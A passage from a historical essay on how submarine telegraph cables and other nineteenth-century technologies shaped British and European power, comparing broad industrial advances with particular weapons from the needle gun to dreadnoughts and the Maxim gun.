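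Repairs depended on the precise measurement that Thomson had insisted on. If each mile of wire has a resistance of four ohms and engineers on shore measure 1,200, the break is roughly 300 miles out. A ship then steamed there and dragged a hook along the seabed to catch the cable. By the 1890s British companies owned about 24 of the world's 30 cable ships.

A company also needed landing rights, a government's permission to bring a cable ashore. Field's American company had obtained a fifty-year monopoly on landing cables in Newfoundland, the nearest part of North America to Ireland. Hunt considers this monopoly and Field himself the company's most valuable assets. Competitors had to run longer cables to places like Nova Scotia or the French island of Saint-Pierre.

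### How much faster was the news?

| Route | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| London to New York | About ten days by steamship | About one day from 1866, including relays on land |
| London to Bombay | Five months or more by sail in the 1830s; about a month by steamship and overland in the 1850s; about a week by land telegraph from 1865 | About five hours from 1870 |

The land telegraph to India ran through the Ottoman Empire, and operators who knew no English often garbled the messages. The 1870 cable ran mostly under the sea, via Gibraltar, Malta, Suez and Aden, and British staff operated the whole line.

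Cable messages were expensive at first. In 1866, sending twenty words across the Atlantic cost £20, several months' wages for a labourer, so the early customers were mostly governments, newspapers and merchants.

### The cotton trade

Many of the original investors in the Atlantic cable were Liverpool merchants. When Field showed some of them a sample, one broker said it was the thing to tell the price of cotton. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, tested how much faster news of that price was worth. Cotton made up more than half of American exports and a third of British imports. Before the cable, New York merchants bought it without knowing what it would fetch when it arrived in Liverpool. On 30 September 1865, for example, the Liverpool price began to rise, going from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound in two days. The news reached New York on 9 October, and only then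 did the price and exports there rise.

Steinwender collected cotton prices, shipments and freight costs from newspapers in both cities for the 604 working days between July 1865 and July 1867. The papers also printed the date of the latest news from across the ocean, so she knew how old each day's information was. The comparison is unusually clean because merchants couldn't have prepared for the cable. After four failures, almost nobody expected the fifth attempt to work.

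| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool news in New York | 10.03 working days | 1.31 working days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The cotton price gap fell by 35 percent and its variance by 93 percent. Cotton was also getting cheaper as supplies recovered from the American Civil War, so the gap fell only from about 16 to 14 percent of the New York price. Steinwender reasonably prefers to measure the gap in pence, because shippers charged mostly by weight.

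She also compared days within each year, since fast steamers shortened the delay in news before the cable and breakdowns lengthened it afterward. Each extra day of delay raised the variance of the gap by about 23 percent. When she controls separately for the cable's arrival, the estimate falls to 15 percent and is only marginally significant.

The evidence for a rise in exports is weaker. The estimated rise is 37 percent, but it falls to about 25 percent, and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, when four weeks in May 1866 are excluded because the threat of war between Austria and Prussia had stopped the trade. Controlling for transport costs makes the estimated rise much larger. But in those estimates higher transport costs go with more exports, probably because exporters bid up freight rates when they had more to ship, so the larger figures are hard to interpret.

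Steinwender then used a model of the trade to estimate the gain at 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from merchants sending cotton on the right days. The total gain would be worth perhaps 4 percent of all American exports, a large return on one cable. But American growers, merchants and British mills shared the gain, and it hardly changed the balance among the great powers. If the telegraph gave Britain power over other states, that power came from owning the network and controlling its landing points.

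### Why British companies owned the cables

Headrick took up that question in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), a history of telecommunications and international politics. The 1908 figures below come from his *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter based on the book. The 1892 figures are approximate.

| Owner | Share of world cable length, 1892 | 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| British | 66 percent | 56.2 percent |
| American | 16 percent | 19.5 percent |
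| French | 9 percent | 9.4 percent |
| Others, including Danish and German | 9 percent | 14.9 percent |

Britain's investors mattered at least as much as its factories, engineers and gutta-percha. Field reserved 88 of the Atlantic company's 350 shares for Americans but could sell only 27. British buyers took most of the rest within weeks. British firms then learned from expensive failures that nobody else had paid for.

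John Pender, a Manchester cotton merchant, assembled the largest group, the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies. Cowan's *The Story of Cable and Wireless* traces its main route through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea to Bombay, then via Madras to Singapore, Shanghai and Australia. According to Headrick, the group also controlled the Danish company that operated the land lines across Russia to China, and the American company whose cable crossed the Pacific. These lines went where British ships and customers were. King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs* notes that private business made up most telegraph traffic, on land and under the sea.

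The government supported the industry from the start. It offered the first Atlantic cable £14,000 a year, or 4 percent of its capital, and American Heritage reports that the government wanted priority for its own messages in return. It also guaranteed the investors in the Red Sea cable, so taxpayers kept paying for decades after the cable broke. Ministers then left most routes to the companies until the army needed one. In January 1879 a Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana, and the news took about three weeks to reach London. By the end of that year a subsidised cable ran down the east coast of Africa.

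The Pacific was different because the state became an owner there. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, campaigned for a cable from Canada to Australia that touched only British territory. Boyce (2000), in *Imperial dreams and national realities*, dates the struggle over it from 1879 to 1902. The Eastern group opposed a competitor to its Australian line, and the Treasury saw little profit in the cable. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and three Australian states eventually shared the cost.

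The Pacific cable had to avoid Hawaii, which the United States had annexed, so its first stretch ran nearly 3,500 nautical miles from Vancouver Island to Fanning Island. By Thomson's rule, a cable of the 1866 design would have carried signals less than a third as fast over that distance as across the Atlantic. To compensate, the makers used about twice as much copper per mile. Hunt (2020) explains in *Full Circle* that the cable completed the "All Red Line", a circuit of the globe on British territory, which maps of the time coloured red. Two years later, in his speech *Our Empire Cables*, Fleming (1904) called for a complete set of state-controlled British cables around the world.

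Historians disagree about how much strategy explains the growth of the cable network. Kennedy (1971), in *Imperial cable communications and strategy, 1870-1914*, treated the network as an instrument of imperial defence. Müller and Tworek, in *The telegraph and the bank*, focus on the businessmen who built lines where they expected trade. Some media historians also think that accounts like Kennedy's exaggerate the struggle between states, because British, Danish, American and French companies often fixed prices and shared revenue. Strategy and trade explain different routes. Merchants would have paid for the lines to New York and Bombay even if the lines had no military use, but nobody would have laid a cable across the Pacific by way of Fanning Island for profit.

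### The telegraph in India

The telegraph's reputation as a tool of imperial rule dates from the Indian rebellion of 1857. The East India Company had built several thousand miles of line during the 1850s. On 11 May, as mutineers from Meerut entered Delhi, clerks in the city's telegraph office sent a warning north. British officers in Lahore received it and disarmed their Indian regiments two days later, before most of the men knew what had happened. The Punjab stayed under British control and supplied many of the troops who retook Delhi in September.

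The warning probably made a real difference in the Punjab, but King's Collections somewhat overstates the case when it says the telegraph proved its "undeniable worth" in the rebellion. Rebels cut hundreds of miles of wire, and the British still needed more than a year and large reinforcements to win. No cable yet linked Britain to India, so London heard of the outbreak about six weeks later.

After 1870 ministers in London could question a viceroy's decision the same day, though they could not always make him obey. In September 1878 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, had orders to wait before sending a mission to Afghanistan. He sent it anyway, the Afghans turned it back at the frontier, and Britain was at war there by November. The cable made it easier for London to supervise its officials, but it also let them ask for troops and money sooner, which could pull London into wars it had not planned.

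### Fashoda and the speed of diplomacy

In July 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after a two-year march from the west coast of Africa. With fewer than 150 men, he claimed the area for France. On 19 September General Herbert Kitchener, who had just defeated the Mahdist state in Sudan, arrived with gunboats and about ten times as many soldiers. The two officers agreed to leave the matter to their governments.

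Kitchener's telegraph line followed his army up the Nile, so his report reached London within days. Marchand had food and had already beaten off one Mahdist attack, but the report described the French as short of supplies and lucky that Kitchener had come before the Mahdists destroyed them. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, had no way to check. He had to ask the British to carry a message to Marchand, whose own account reached Paris only in late October, with a captain who had travelled by way of Cairo. France ordered a withdrawal at the start of November.

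The delay let British ministers set the terms of the argument for a month, which must have been humiliating for the French. The telegraph somewhat strengthened Britain's already strong position at Fashoda, but France would almost certainly have given way even if Marchand had had his own cable. The Royal Navy was far stronger than the French fleet, Russia would not fight over the place, and the Dreyfus affair had deeply divided French politics.

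Critics of telegraphic diplomacy had a different complaint, that it left governments too little time to think. In November 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from the British steamer *Trent*. News and replies each took nearly two weeks to cross the Atlantic, and by the time the British demand reached Washington, tempers had cooled enough for Abraham Lincoln's government to release the men. In July 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and then declared war by telegram. Telegrams were also short, often in code, and arrived out of order, so ministers could easily mistake an old position for a new one.

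Slow messages could cause wars too. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that most angered the United States. Congress, which had not heard the news, declared war two days later. A cable might well have prevented the war. In 1914 the pressure to act quickly came mainly from army plans that depended on mobilising first. Austria-Hungary also had time to think, since it sent its ultimatum almost four weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo, and it chose to give Serbia only 48 hours to reply.

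### Cutting Germany's cables

In a 1925 talk reported in the newspaper article *All-British Cables*, Sir Charles Bright, a son of the 1858 cable's engineer, said that countries at war had never hesitated much to cut cables. An international convention of 1884 protected cables in peacetime but did not restrict states at war. In 1898 the American commodore George Dewey cut the cable from Manila to Hong Kong, which isolated the Spanish governor but also forced Dewey to send his own reports to Hong Kong by ship.

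By 1914 Britain was well prepared for attacks on its telegraph cables. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, had received the *Report of the Standing Sub-Committee* (1911) on submarine cables in wartime. By one count from that year, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate the United Kingdom, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. The cables to the Continent were the weak point. The committee's later paper *Direct Wireless Telegraph Communication with Russia* quotes the sub-committee's advice to prepare wireless stations for emergencies, because an enemy might interrupt those cables.

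Britain declared war late on 4 August 1914. Before dawn the next day, the Post Office cable ship *Alert* was in the Channel, pulling up and cutting the German cables that ran to France, Spain, the Canary Islands and, by way of the Azores, New York. The Allies then targeted Germany's long-distance radio stations. In late August, as British and French troops approached, the Germans blew up their station in Togo, which linked Berlin to the African colonies. Germany had lost its Pacific stations by the autumn.

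German cruisers tried to cut British cables in return. One cut the Pacific cable at Fanning Island in September. The *Emden* landed men at the Cocos Islands station in November, but the operators had already called for help, and an Australian cruiser destroyed the German ship that morning. Britain had the ships and spare cable to repair both lines quickly, while Germany could not repair its own because the Royal Navy controlled the water above them.

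The British and French then turned the captured cables to their own use. According to StudyLight's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, which reproduces an old encyclopedia article, they took 20,000 nautical miles of German cable during the war. They diverted one of the New York lines to Halifax, Canada, where it joined the Pacific cable in 1917, and the other to Brest, France.

Germany could still send radio messages to the United States from a powerful transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, but anyone could listen in, and American officials supervised the receiving stations. For more private messages, Germany relied on neutrals. Sweden passed German messages off as its own, but sent them over cables that the British could read. Britain also read neutral merchants' telegrams, which helped it identify which cargoes were really going to Germany. This routine work for the naval blockade was probably the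 most valuable use Britain made of its control of the cables during the war.

### The Zimmermann telegram

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent his ambassador in Washington a coded message to pass on to Mexico. He wrote that German submarines would start sinking ships without restriction on 1 February. If the United States then entered the war, Germany would offer Mexico an alliance, money, and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

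Zimmermann sent the telegram over the American government's line from its embassy in Berlin, which President Woodrow Wilson had let German diplomats use for coded messages to help with peace talks. The line ran through Copenhagen and London, so a British station relayed the telegram. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office, had part of the text the next day.

Its chief, Captain Reginald Hall, could not simply hand it over, because the Germans would then have learned that he could read their codes, and the Americans that he was reading their cables. The German legation in Mexico did not have the new codebook, so the German ambassador in Washington sent the message on by ordinary commercial telegraph in an older code, which Room 40 knew much better. A British agent in Mexico City obtained a copy, which gave Hall almost the full text and let him pretend that the leak had happened in Mexico.

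The British gave the telegram to the American ambassador on 23 February, and newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many Americans suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted on 3 March that he had sent it.

The United States would probably have entered the war that spring without the Zimmermann telegram. Wilson had already broken off relations with Germany on 3 February over submarine warfare. Even after the telegram was published, a small group of senators blocked his bill to arm merchant ships. He did not ask for war until 2 April, after submarines had sunk three American ships in mid-March, and he mentioned the telegram in only one sentence of his speech. Congress agreed by large majorities on 6 April. The telegram made the threat real to people in the West and Southwest, for whom a submarine off Ireland was remote, and it may have brought the declaration forward by a few weeks.

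Control of the cables gave Britain an opportunity to intercept the telegram, but its success then depended mostly on Room 40 and German carelessness. If Germany's own line to New York had not been cut in 1914, the first message would never have passed through a British station, and Hall would not have known to look for the second. But the coded messages were useless without Room 40. The most important copy came from a Mexican telegraph office that Britain didn't control, and Room 40 could read it because the Germans had reused an old code. Codebreaking also worked where the cables were no help, as with the German navy's radio signals.

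### Rival cables and radio

British control of the cables also gave other countries a reason to stop depending on them. Headrick dates Britain's first use of this control as a weapon to the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when it censored telegrams to southern Africa and banned coded ones. The restrictions affected French and German officials who were only trying to reach their own colonies, and both governments began to build their own networks. Germany had a cable to New York by 1900 and soon began manufacturing its own cable.

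Headrick calls these efforts "hopeless", since cables were expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. That was true for Germany, which lost all its important lines within hours of war breaking out. In peacetime, though, its cables had given it a way round the British censor. France, which was on the winning side, kept its own cables.

American companies were a bigger commercial threat. Western Union and Commercial Cable owned the busiest Atlantic cables, and in 1911 Western Union leased the last two owned by British firms. Britain lost much less power than this might suggest, because the American cables still came ashore in Ireland, Cornwall and Canada, and censors moved into the stations in 1914. They could control traffic there regardless of who owned the cables.

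Radio needed no cable landings, and it grew partly out of the cable industry. Hunt (2020), in *To Rule the Waves*, shows how the industry's demand for electrical knowledge stimulated British physics, including the theory of the electromagnetic field. That theory led Heinrich Hertz to discover radio waves, which Guglielmo Marconi then turned into a business. Marconi opened the first transatlantic stations in 1907, between Ireland and Nova Scotia. They were enormous because they used wavelengths of a kilometre or more. A pair of such stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable, but they broke down more often and suffered from storms. Before 1914 radio took little of the cables' business on land and was used mainly to reach ships.

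After the war the other powers invested heavily in long-distance radio. By Headrick's figures, in 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of long-distance transmitters and France 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700 and defeated Germany 600. France had few cables and wanted a way around Britain's. Britain was short of money, and radio was less urgent for it because it already had its cables.

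Marconi's shortwave sets of 1924 needed a fiftieth of the electricity that long-wave radio used, and within six months of opening, the British Post Office's shortwave service had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. By then radio had made Britain's codebreakers more useful, since anybody could intercept it. Cables were more secure, because an enemy had to find them on the sea floor before listening to them. The British government therefore merged the country's cable and radio businesses, so that radio could pay for lines that hardly anyone used, such as the one from Sierra Leone to Ascension Island.

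## Did broad advances matter more than weapons?

Britain's lead in submarine cables lasted about half a century. Few weapons have kept one European power ahead of the others for even ten years, but a state can win a war in a few weeks, and a short lead at the right moment may matter more than a long one. A fair comparison asks the same three questions about both kinds of invention:

1. How large was the advantage over what the other side had?
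2. How long did it last before rivals copied or bettered it?
3. What would probably have happened without it?

The answer to the last question depends on what would have been used instead. A Prussian soldier without a breech-loading rifle would have carried a good muzzle-loader. If broad advances mattered more, states with better railways, ships and factories should usually have beaten states with better weapons, and leads in weapons should have disappeared sooner than leads in those broader technologies.

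### Prussia's rifle and railways

The Prussian army adopted the Dreyse needle gun in the 1840s. It was a breech-loader, so a soldier could load a cartridge at the back of the barrel while lying down, and he could fire about five shots a minute. An Austrian with a Lorenz muzzle-loader had to stand to ram powder and bullet down from the front, and fired two or three. Other armies were unimpressed by the Prussian gun, partly because gas escaped from its breech and shortened its range. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Austrian emperor and many of his officers also thought that rapid fire would tempt soldiers to waste ammunition.

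Prussia and Austria went to war in June 1866. At Trautenau on 27 June, the Austrians drove a Prussian corps from the field but lost about 4,800 men, compared with 1,300 for the Prussians. A week later, at Königgrätz, each side had about 220,000 men. The Austrians lost around 44,000, half of them captured, and the Prussians lost about 9,000.

The needle gun was deadlier because the Austrians attacked in dense columns. Their commanders had trained the infantry to fight this way after French bayonet charges beat them in Italy in 1859. Latta (2023), in *Battle of Königgrätz*, credits Prussia's victory to rifled artillery as well as breech-loading rifles and more flexible tactics. But Austria had the better artillery in 1866, and its fire covered the Austrian retreat.

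The railways helped Prussia mainly before the battle. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, used five railway lines to move 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the frontier in three weeks. Austria started mobilising first but had only one line. Moltke's armies left the trains at widely separated points and marched towards each other. He directed them by telegraph from Berlin until the end of June. On the night before Königgrätz he had no working telegraph line to the Crown Prince's army, so officers carried the order on horseback.

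Prussia's quick victory over Austria in 1866 probably needed both the needle gun and the railways. At Königgrätz, the Prussians already on the field had to hold off a larger Austrian force for hours until the Crown Prince arrived, and with muzzle-loaders they might well have broken. Without the railways, Moltke could not have had three armies in Bohemia so early. Italy's entry into the war on Prussia's side also helped, because Austria had to keep a large army in the south.

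The war of 1870 against France better separates the effect of weapons from that of broad advances. According to Weapons and Warfare, every army in Europe was rushing to buy breech-loaders within days of Königgrätz. France adopted the Chassepot, which had a rubber seal and about twice the range of the Prussian needle gun. Prussia had been ahead for about 25 years, while nobody wanted to copy its rifle, but fell behind within four years of proving the design in battle. At Saint-Privat on 18 August 1870, French rifle fire killed or wounded about 8,000 men of the Prussian Guard in an afternoon.

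France lost the war anyway, partly because of a different weapon. The German artillery had steel breech-loading guns, made by Krupp, that fired shells that burst on impact. The French still had bronze muzzle-loaders, and the time fuses on their shells let them burst only at certain distances. At Sedan on 1 September, hundreds of German guns on the surrounding hills trapped a French army, and Napoleon III surrendered with it. Krupp had offered to sell its guns to France before the war.

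By then the Germans had also assembled their army at the frontier faster than the French. They moved about 460,000 men there in eighteen days, while France had little more than 200,000 in place at the end of July. French railways were good, but regiments left for the front before their reservists had joined them. Some reservists from northern France had to report to a depot in Algeria before travelling to the Rhine. After the Germans crossed into France, their own supply trains jammed, and the troops lived largely off French farms. The railways gave Germany a large advantage for about three weeks, and only because the General Staff, which planned campaigns in peacetime, had prepared the timetables.

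Weapons and Warfare argues that the Prussian staff's advantage lasted longer than any technological one. Other armies copied its war games, written plans and spiked helmets, but no other staff had as much power. The claim is sweeping, though the events of 1870 fit it.

Before railways, an army had to find most of its food where it marched, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made substantial use of railways in war. They found no significant rise after the French Revolution, the usual starting date for the mass army. Countries with more railway had larger armies, and once they allowed for this, the jump after 1859 was much smaller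 and no longer significant.

Governments may have built railways because they expected a big war. To account for this, Onorato and colleagues predicted each great power's network from those of its neighbours that were not great powers, and got similar results. The method is sensible but doesn't fully rule out the problem, since neighbours often industrialised together. Onorato and colleagues also accept that the telegraph and breech-loading rifles made large armies more useful. Because every great power built railways, army size alone can't show which of them became stronger relative to the others.

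### Ironclads and dreadnoughts

Navies copied one another even faster, usually without fighting. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman calls Europe between 1815 and 1914 an "armed peace". The great powers fought each other less often than before, but their military spending rose by about 1.7 percent a year, and they improved weapons through research. In 1845, for example, the Royal Navy tested the screw propeller by setting a screw steamer against a paddle steamer in a tug-of-war.

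Explosive shells gave navies a reason to armour their ships. In 1853 Russian ships firing shells destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope, on the Black Sea. Hoffman treats this as a lopsided victory of new weapons over old. But the Russians had six ships of the line and the largest Ottoman ships were frigates, so the Russians would probably have won with solid shot too.

France's *Gloire*, which entered service in 1860, had a wooden hull covered with iron plates about four and a half inches thick. Almost no gun then at sea could pierce them at normal range. The *Gloire* was unmatched for about a year, until Britain commissioned HMS *Warrior* in August 1861. *Warrior* was faster and more than 50 percent larger, and its hull was made entirely of iron.

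French yards put armour on wooden hulls partly because French industry could not yet supply enough iron for whole ships. The idea of armouring ships was already known outside France. The British and French navies had both built armoured floating batteries, and the French ones had bombarded a Russian fort in 1855. If France had not built the *Gloire*, some navy would probably have launched an armoured seagoing ship within a few years. Neither the *Gloire* nor Britain's *Warrior* ever fought, and the race mostly made both navies more expensive.

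HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British fleet in December 1906, was a bigger step. Earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and steam turbines that made it about three knots faster than its predecessors. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. Britain's lead in this type of ship therefore lasted almost three years, all of them in peacetime.

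Some British critics thought that their navy had thrown away its lead, because its dozens of older battleships now counted for much less. Germany could start again almost level. In 1908 it began laying down four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain responded by ordering eight. By August 1914 the two navies had roughly the following numbers:

| Ships in August 1914 | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
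|---|---|---|---|
| Older battleships | 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |

Counts differ by a ship or two, depending on which new vessels they include, but HMS Dreadnought, the most famous warship of the age, barely changed the ratio between the two fleets. Similar battleships would probably have appeared without Britain, since the United States and Japan were already planning them.

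Dreadnoughts still mattered. If Britain had stopped building them, it could have lost control of the North Sea, and with it the blockade of Germany. But Britain could keep building them because it had the shipyards and the tax revenue. Industry alone wasn't enough, either. Germany led in steel, but it also had to pay for an army that could fight France and Russia, and from 1912 it gave the army priority.

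### Omdurman and Adwa

In Africa, a weapon could have an enormous effect in a single morning. On 2 September 1898 Kitchener's army met the Mahdist army outside Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. The Mahdists attacked in daylight over open ground, and few got within a few hundred yards of his troops. Two years earlier, on 1 March 1896, an Italian army that had invaded Ethiopia met the army of the emperor Menelik II at Adwa.

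| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Invading army | 15,000 to 18,000 Italians and Eritreans | about 25,000 British, Egyptians and Sudanese |
| Defending army | about 100,000 Ethiopians | about 50,000 Mahdists |
| Invaders' heavy weapons | 56 guns | 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land, and more on gunboats |
| Invaders killed | about 6,000 | 48 |
| Defenders killed | roughly 4,000 to 7,000 | about 11,000 |

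Estimates vary for both battles, especially for the African armies. Nobody can say how many men the Maxim guns killed at Omdurman, because artillery and thousands of rifles were firing too.

Menelik had closed most of the gap in weapons before Adwa. His army had quick-firing guns and tens of thousands of modern rifles, some of them supplied by Italy when it still hoped to make him a client. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, advanced by night in separate columns with a poor map. The columns lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. The Italians were certainly overconfident, as Connections says in its review of Headrick's *Power over Peoples*, but by 1896 they had little of the technological superiority that the review says they forfeited.

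Food mattered at Adwa too. Menelik's army had almost exhausted the food in the surrounding country and might have gone home within days. Baratieri's own supplies were low, and he had considered retreating. Then the prime minister, Francesco Crispi, sent him a telegram accusing him of fighting a feeble war. The telegraph let Rome push its general into battle without knowing enough to see why he was waiting.

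Earlier campaigns in Sudan help separate the effects of weapons from those of transport. In 1883 an Egyptian force of about 10,000 under William Hicks, a retired British officer, marched into the dry country west of the Nile with modern rifles, Krupp guns and early machine guns. The Mahdists cut the force off from water and killed almost all of its men. In January 1885 a British column with breech-loaders defeated a much larger force at Abu Klea, but it reached Khartoum two days after the city had fallen because the expedition had taken months to get up the Nile.

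Kitchener had better weapons than either force, but he also had a railway. In 1897 his engineers laid about 230 miles of track across the Nubian Desert, bypassing a great bend in the Nile and cutting a journey of about eighteen days by camel and steamer to one day. The line carried food, ammunition and gunboats in sections. Without it, he could probably have won a battle like Omdurman only much later and with a smaller army. But the 25,000 men it delivered would have been in great danger without modern rifles, artillery and Maxim guns.

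The dates of the conquests give some support to the claim that weapons mattered more. The partition of Africa came decades after the first river steamers and daily quinine, but soon after the new guns. Most European armies got breech-loaders between 1866 and the early 1870s, repeating rifles in the 1880s and Maxim guns after 1884. But rivalry between European governments also intensified in the 1880s, so the dates don't prove that guns caused the partition.

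Rapid-firing guns were less useful against opponents who avoided charging. Headrick noted in his 1979 article that colonial opponents usually attacked, which gave the advantage to men with such guns, and that guerrillas were remarkably hard to put down. In 1914, European armies learned how destructive these guns were against their own attacks.

### The long lead in gunpowder

Hoffman has the best argument that military technology mattered most. By 1800, long before the Maxim gun, Europeans held about 35 percent of the world's land, including Europe itself and former colonies. The Industrial Revolution had hardly begun outside Britain, so steamships, telegraphs and refined quinine can't explain that. Hoffman credits gunpowder technology, by which he means firearms, artillery, armed ships and fortresses, together with the drill, supply and administration that made them effective.

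Hoffman cites Francisco Pizarro, who in 1532 surprised an Inca bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 with 167 men and captured the emperor. He also cites the Portuguese fort at Malacca, on the Malay coast, which held out in 1568 against a besieging force ten times as large as the garrison and its allies. "It allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence," he told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016).

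Gunpowder came from China, and Asian armies used it skilfully, so Hoffman also has to explain why Europe pulled ahead. He compares European politics to a tournament, in which contestants spend heavily for a chance at a prize. Kings fought often, for territory, religion or glory, and none was strong enough to end the contest. In the 1780s military spending took about 7 percent of national income in France and 12 percent in Britain. Relative to wages, both countries spent more than twice as much per head as China. Rulers learned from each war how to improve their weapons, and their rivals soon copied the improvements.

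In the nineteenth century, research made weapons improve faster. Hoffman measures this improvement with an index of how many people a weapon could theoretically kill. By his highest estimate, killing power per member of a gun crew rose by 5.1 percent a year between 1765 and 1898, or about 750-fold in all. He warns that theoretical killing power doesn't guarantee victory. That estimate is based on the French 75 mm gun of 1898, which was of little use against trenches.

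The claim that most European expansion came after 1800 depends on an uncertain estimate of how much land Europeans controlled by then. By 1914 they controlled or had once controlled 84 percent of the world's land. If the figure for 1800 was 35 percent, almost two thirds of the expansion outside Europe came after that date. Hoffman recalculated the 1800 figure and got between 36 and 51 percent, depending on how much of the territory Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia they really controlled. If it was 51 percent, less than half of the expansion came after 1800.

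Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, finds the book's argument persuasive but thinks it neglects finance and natural resources. Britain, for example, could borrow cheaply from its own merchants and had coal close to its growing towns. Both objections shift the explanation back towards the wider economy.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much of a military advantage before the Industrial Revolution. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that the innovations that transformed war in Europe were missing from expeditions overseas. European kings had huge armies of drilled musketeers, but the forces they sent abroad were tiny. He thinks these expeditions succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers. Gordon's *Empires of the Weak*, a review of Sharman's book of the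 same name, describes how Sharman contrasts the land empires of the Qing, Mughals and Ottomans, which lasted for centuries, with European maritime empires, many of which lasted only decades. In 1698, for example, the Omanis took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa after a siege of nearly three years.

Hoffman agrees that allies were crucial but counts them as evidence that weapons mattered. In the last campaign against the Aztec capital, Hernán Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies. Hoffman thinks they joined him because his horsemen, armour and thirteen small armed galleys made him look likely to win. That is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any successful alliance could count as evidence of better weapons. Cortés's need for so many allies is also good evidence that his weapons weren't enough on their own.

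Sharman overstates his case for eighteenth-century India. By the 1790s the East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, mostly from Bengal, and the British controlled the sea. Both helped it defeat Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build a navy. The Company therefore had a structural advantage, though it came at least as much from money and ships as from muskets. Similar weapons also produced very different results in different places. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Power over Peoples*, the methods Spain used to conquer Mexico and Peru failed in Chile and Africa.

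Hoffman and Sharman disagree mainly about the years from 1500 to 1800. In his article, Sharman doesn't deny that Europeans had better arms in the nineteenth century, and Hoffman accepts Headrick's point that weapons were most effective when steam transport carried them. Hoffman reports that late eighteenth-century firearms were useless to the Spanish against Comanche raiders on the northern edge of their American empire. Conquest there required railways and steamboats as well as better guns.

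Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample from after 1918 to the claim that broad advances matter more than weapons, even though the first bomb needed an enormous industrial base, with about 130,000 people working on it at the peak. The American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and it gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour in Eastern Europe. But the Soviet bomb did not restore the old balance of power, because once both sides could destroy each other's cities, neither could use a larger army or economy to conquer the other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) classes nuclear weapons as favouring the defence. They can also protect a weak state from a much stronger one. North Korea, a poor country, tested its first bomb in 2006, and no telegraph or railway could have deterred the United States in the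 same way.

### What survives of the claim

Comparing broad advances with weapons easily favours whatever succeeded. Steam and the telegraph are famous because they worked, while few people remember Isambard Kingdom Brunel's atmospheric railway, which drew trains by air pressure and closed in 1848 after about a year. Among weapons, the Maxim gun is famous, but an earlier French machine gun, the mitrailleuse, was used poorly in 1870. The French kept it so secret that few officers knew how to use it, and they often placed it too far back, like a cannon.

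The comparison also tends to set one model of a weapon against a whole family of civilian machines. The needle gun was obsolete in a few years, but so was any particular steam engine. If "steam" covers everything from James Watt's engine to the turbine, then "firearms" should cover everything from the musket to the Maxim, and Europe's lead in firearms over most of Africa and Asia lasted for generations. Hoffman's gunpowder technology is such a family. It improved for centuries and led to many further inventions, much like a general-purpose technology, although nearly all its uses were military. His evidence counts against the idea that civilian technology mattered most, but it gives much less support to the importance of particular weapons.

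Weapons also cannot be fully separated from the industry that made them. Krupp's early fortune came largely from steel tyres for railway wheels. Charles Parsons invented his steam turbine to generate electricity, and it later drove the battleship *Dreadnought*. Weapons-making in turn helped civilian industry. A machine that John Wilkinson developed in the 1770s to bore cannon made the first cylinders accurate enough for Watt's engine.

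Among the great powers between 1815 and 1914, the claim that broad advances mattered more than weapons holds up fairly well. Because rivals had the factories, they answered the *Gloire* in about a year, *Dreadnought* in three, and the needle gun four years after its value became obvious. A new weapon could still help to decide a short war, as in 1866, but it didn't keep a state ahead for long. The states that stayed ahead could replace their weapons quickly and could organise and supply the men who used them.

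The claim that broad advances mattered more than weapons is much weaker for the balance of power between Europe and Africa. Firearms gave European-led armies an advantage in battle at least as large as the one steam gave them on rivers, and that advantage lasted for decades where their opponents couldn't buy modern rifles. Transport and medicine determined how many of those armies could reach the battlefield and stay there. In the conquest of Sudan, at least, it makes little sense to rank either the Maxim gun or the railway above the other.

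## Why did some great powers gain more than others from the same technology?

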